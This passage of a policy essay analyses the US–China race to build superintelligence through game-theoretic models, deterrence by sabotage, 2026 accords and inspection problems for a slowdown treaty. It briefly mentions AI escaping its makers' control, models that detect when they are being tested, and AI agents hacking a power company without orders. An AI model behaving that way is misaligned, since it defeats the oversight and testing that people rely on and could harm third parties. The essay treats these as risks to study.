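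Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the classic model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus caution wins, but everyone loses if the winner's AI is unsafe.

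How much a team dislikes losing to another team is its enmity, e. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

where Δ is its lead in capability. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, there is only a 30% chance of a safe result. It rises to 60% if the lead doubles, or if enmity falls by half. The leader can't be more careful than this, because the follower would then find it worthwhile to cut corners and win.

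The model supports Amodei's view that a bigger lead allows more caution. But it also suggests that how careful a company can be depends most on its closest competitor. American companies are often less than two months apart, so any one of them would have little room to be careful however far behind China was. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) cites a 2025 OpenAI policy that says the company may relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. A rule that applied to all American companies would let them all use the national lead to be more careful.

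One objection is that the model treats caution only as a disadvantage. A bank may prefer an AI system that doesn't leak its data, and a company can lose customers after a serious accident. OpenAI also paused for two weeks in August even though its rivals were close behind, which is a small counterexample to the model.

### The Manhattan Trap and the triple risk

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the main reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence would give one country decisive military power, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded, and the United States would have the same reason to attack a Chinese one. A system that powerful could also escape its makers' control, or give the few people in charge of it enough power to end democracy. On this argument, the more powerful the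 technology, the more dangerous it is to race and the more both countries gain by agreeing not to.

Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. The table shows how America might value each outcome, with 4 as the best.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 4 | 1 |
| America races | 3 | 2 |

America does best by holding back if it expects China to do the same, and by racing if it expects China to race. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks the chance of Chinese restraint is above 50%. Inspections that raised that estimate from 40% to 60% would therefore change its best choice from racing to holding back. But if American leaders valued winning alone at 4 and mutual restraint at 3, racing would be better whatever China did, so more trust would not change the choice.

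The argument's main weakness is that it works only if leaders believe the winner would be in danger too, and Trump usually describes winning as the safe outcome. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* discusses a more detailed model in which a slowdown can fail because the country behind races while the leader pauses. In that model, the follower stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If so, sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing might do more for a slowdown than another export control, though a model can't show that Chinese leaders would respond this way.

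Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering three dangers of a race. The United States could lose it, the race could lead to war, or people could lose control of AI altogether. War could start through misjudgement, because AI is much harder to count than missiles. Each side could think it was stronger, or one could act quickly in a crisis because it feared AI would soon make its nuclear weapons useless. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States improve safety both alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking China into a race.

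The first danger Rendall and colleagues describe, that the United States might lose a race, is also a reason to keep racing. The United States has the better models and would be more likely to lose if it slowed down alone. Their strongest reply concerns the loss of control, since winning would not protect the country from an AI that nobody controls. Their warning about war also depends on how easily AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could thwart even superintelligence.

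### Could threats of sabotage replace trust?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to restrain each other without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. A government that saw a rival seeking dominance could first spy on the project and then secretly damage its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Knowing this, neither government would try to build a system that could dominate the other.

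Frontier projects need large buildings, a lot of power and thousands of delicate machines, so threats to attack them are believable. The trigger for an attack is much less clear, because nobody can point to the training run that turns ordinary competition into a bid for dominance the way everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion. A government might attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late. A company with copies of its model elsewhere could also resume work after an attack. If the target retaliated, sabotage could start the war that Rendall and colleagues fear.

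Wang now leads AI at Meta. In a 22 November essay, he wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly superior superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Deterrence would do little about that risk if no foreign government had seen a company's model as a threat before the company lost control of it.

### What governments have done

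On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection: each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check those controls, brings in an outside auditor, and makes a board committee responsible for fixing problems.

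The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, and it doesn't limit the speed of AI development. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that, according to the text, the steps may eventually become law. The accord could make a later slowdown easier to check, because an auditor who knows how a company trains its models can also notice when the company breaks a promise to wait.

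Trump and Xi had met in Washington a few days earlier. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. For example, if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, the US government could quickly explain that nobody had ordered it.

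The next talks were due in Shenzhen in November. Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet.

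Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI carry out major military actions by itself. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

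The agreement goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is unlikely to affect the pace of frontier AI development, because a country can keep people in charge of its weapons while training better models as fast as it likes. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and the United States had tightened its limits on rented compute three days before the meeting.

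Trump sounded more open to rules afterwards. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

### What each side would have to verify

Amodei compares a speed limit on AI self-improvement to the arms control treaties of the Cold War. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The test ban treaty of 1963 covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. A slowdown agreement would similarly have to cover activities that inspectors could check.

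| What to verify | What inspectors could use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips each country has, and where | Sales records, power use, satellite images and visits | Smuggled chips, new domestic chips and small sites |
| Whether a data centre is training a large model | Saved copies of the model and records of its training | Companies would have to reveal valuable secrets |
| Whether a company uses a new model to build the next one | Records of the models that its research agents run on | Inspectors need constant access inside the company |
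| Whether a model is safe enough to continue | Tests that both countries accept | Some models can tell when someone is testing them |

Large sites are the easiest to find because they use so much power. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs roughly 170 megawatts. Checking what the chips do is harder. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are working on. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat short parts of the run to see whether they got the same copies. This could catch a false record, but only on chips the inspectors knew about.

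A limit on compute would also become weaker over time. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after two years a developer could train a model within the limit that would originally have needed four times as much compute.

The United States would mainly want to know about undeclared Chinese data centres, including any that use Huawei chips rather than chips sold by American companies. China would need to see the models that American companies use internally for months before release, because otherwise it could not tell a real slowdown from a delay in releasing models.

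Inspectors wouldn't have to catch cheating immediately. If both countries agreed to half speed and one secretly continued at full speed, it would gain half a month of progress every month, or two months after four months of cheating. If China cheated for that long, America's seven-month lead would shrink to five, but if America did, China would fall nine months behind. China would then have good reason to ask for close inspection of American companies, which would be hard to reconcile with Trump's statement in September that he was "not looking to open it up."
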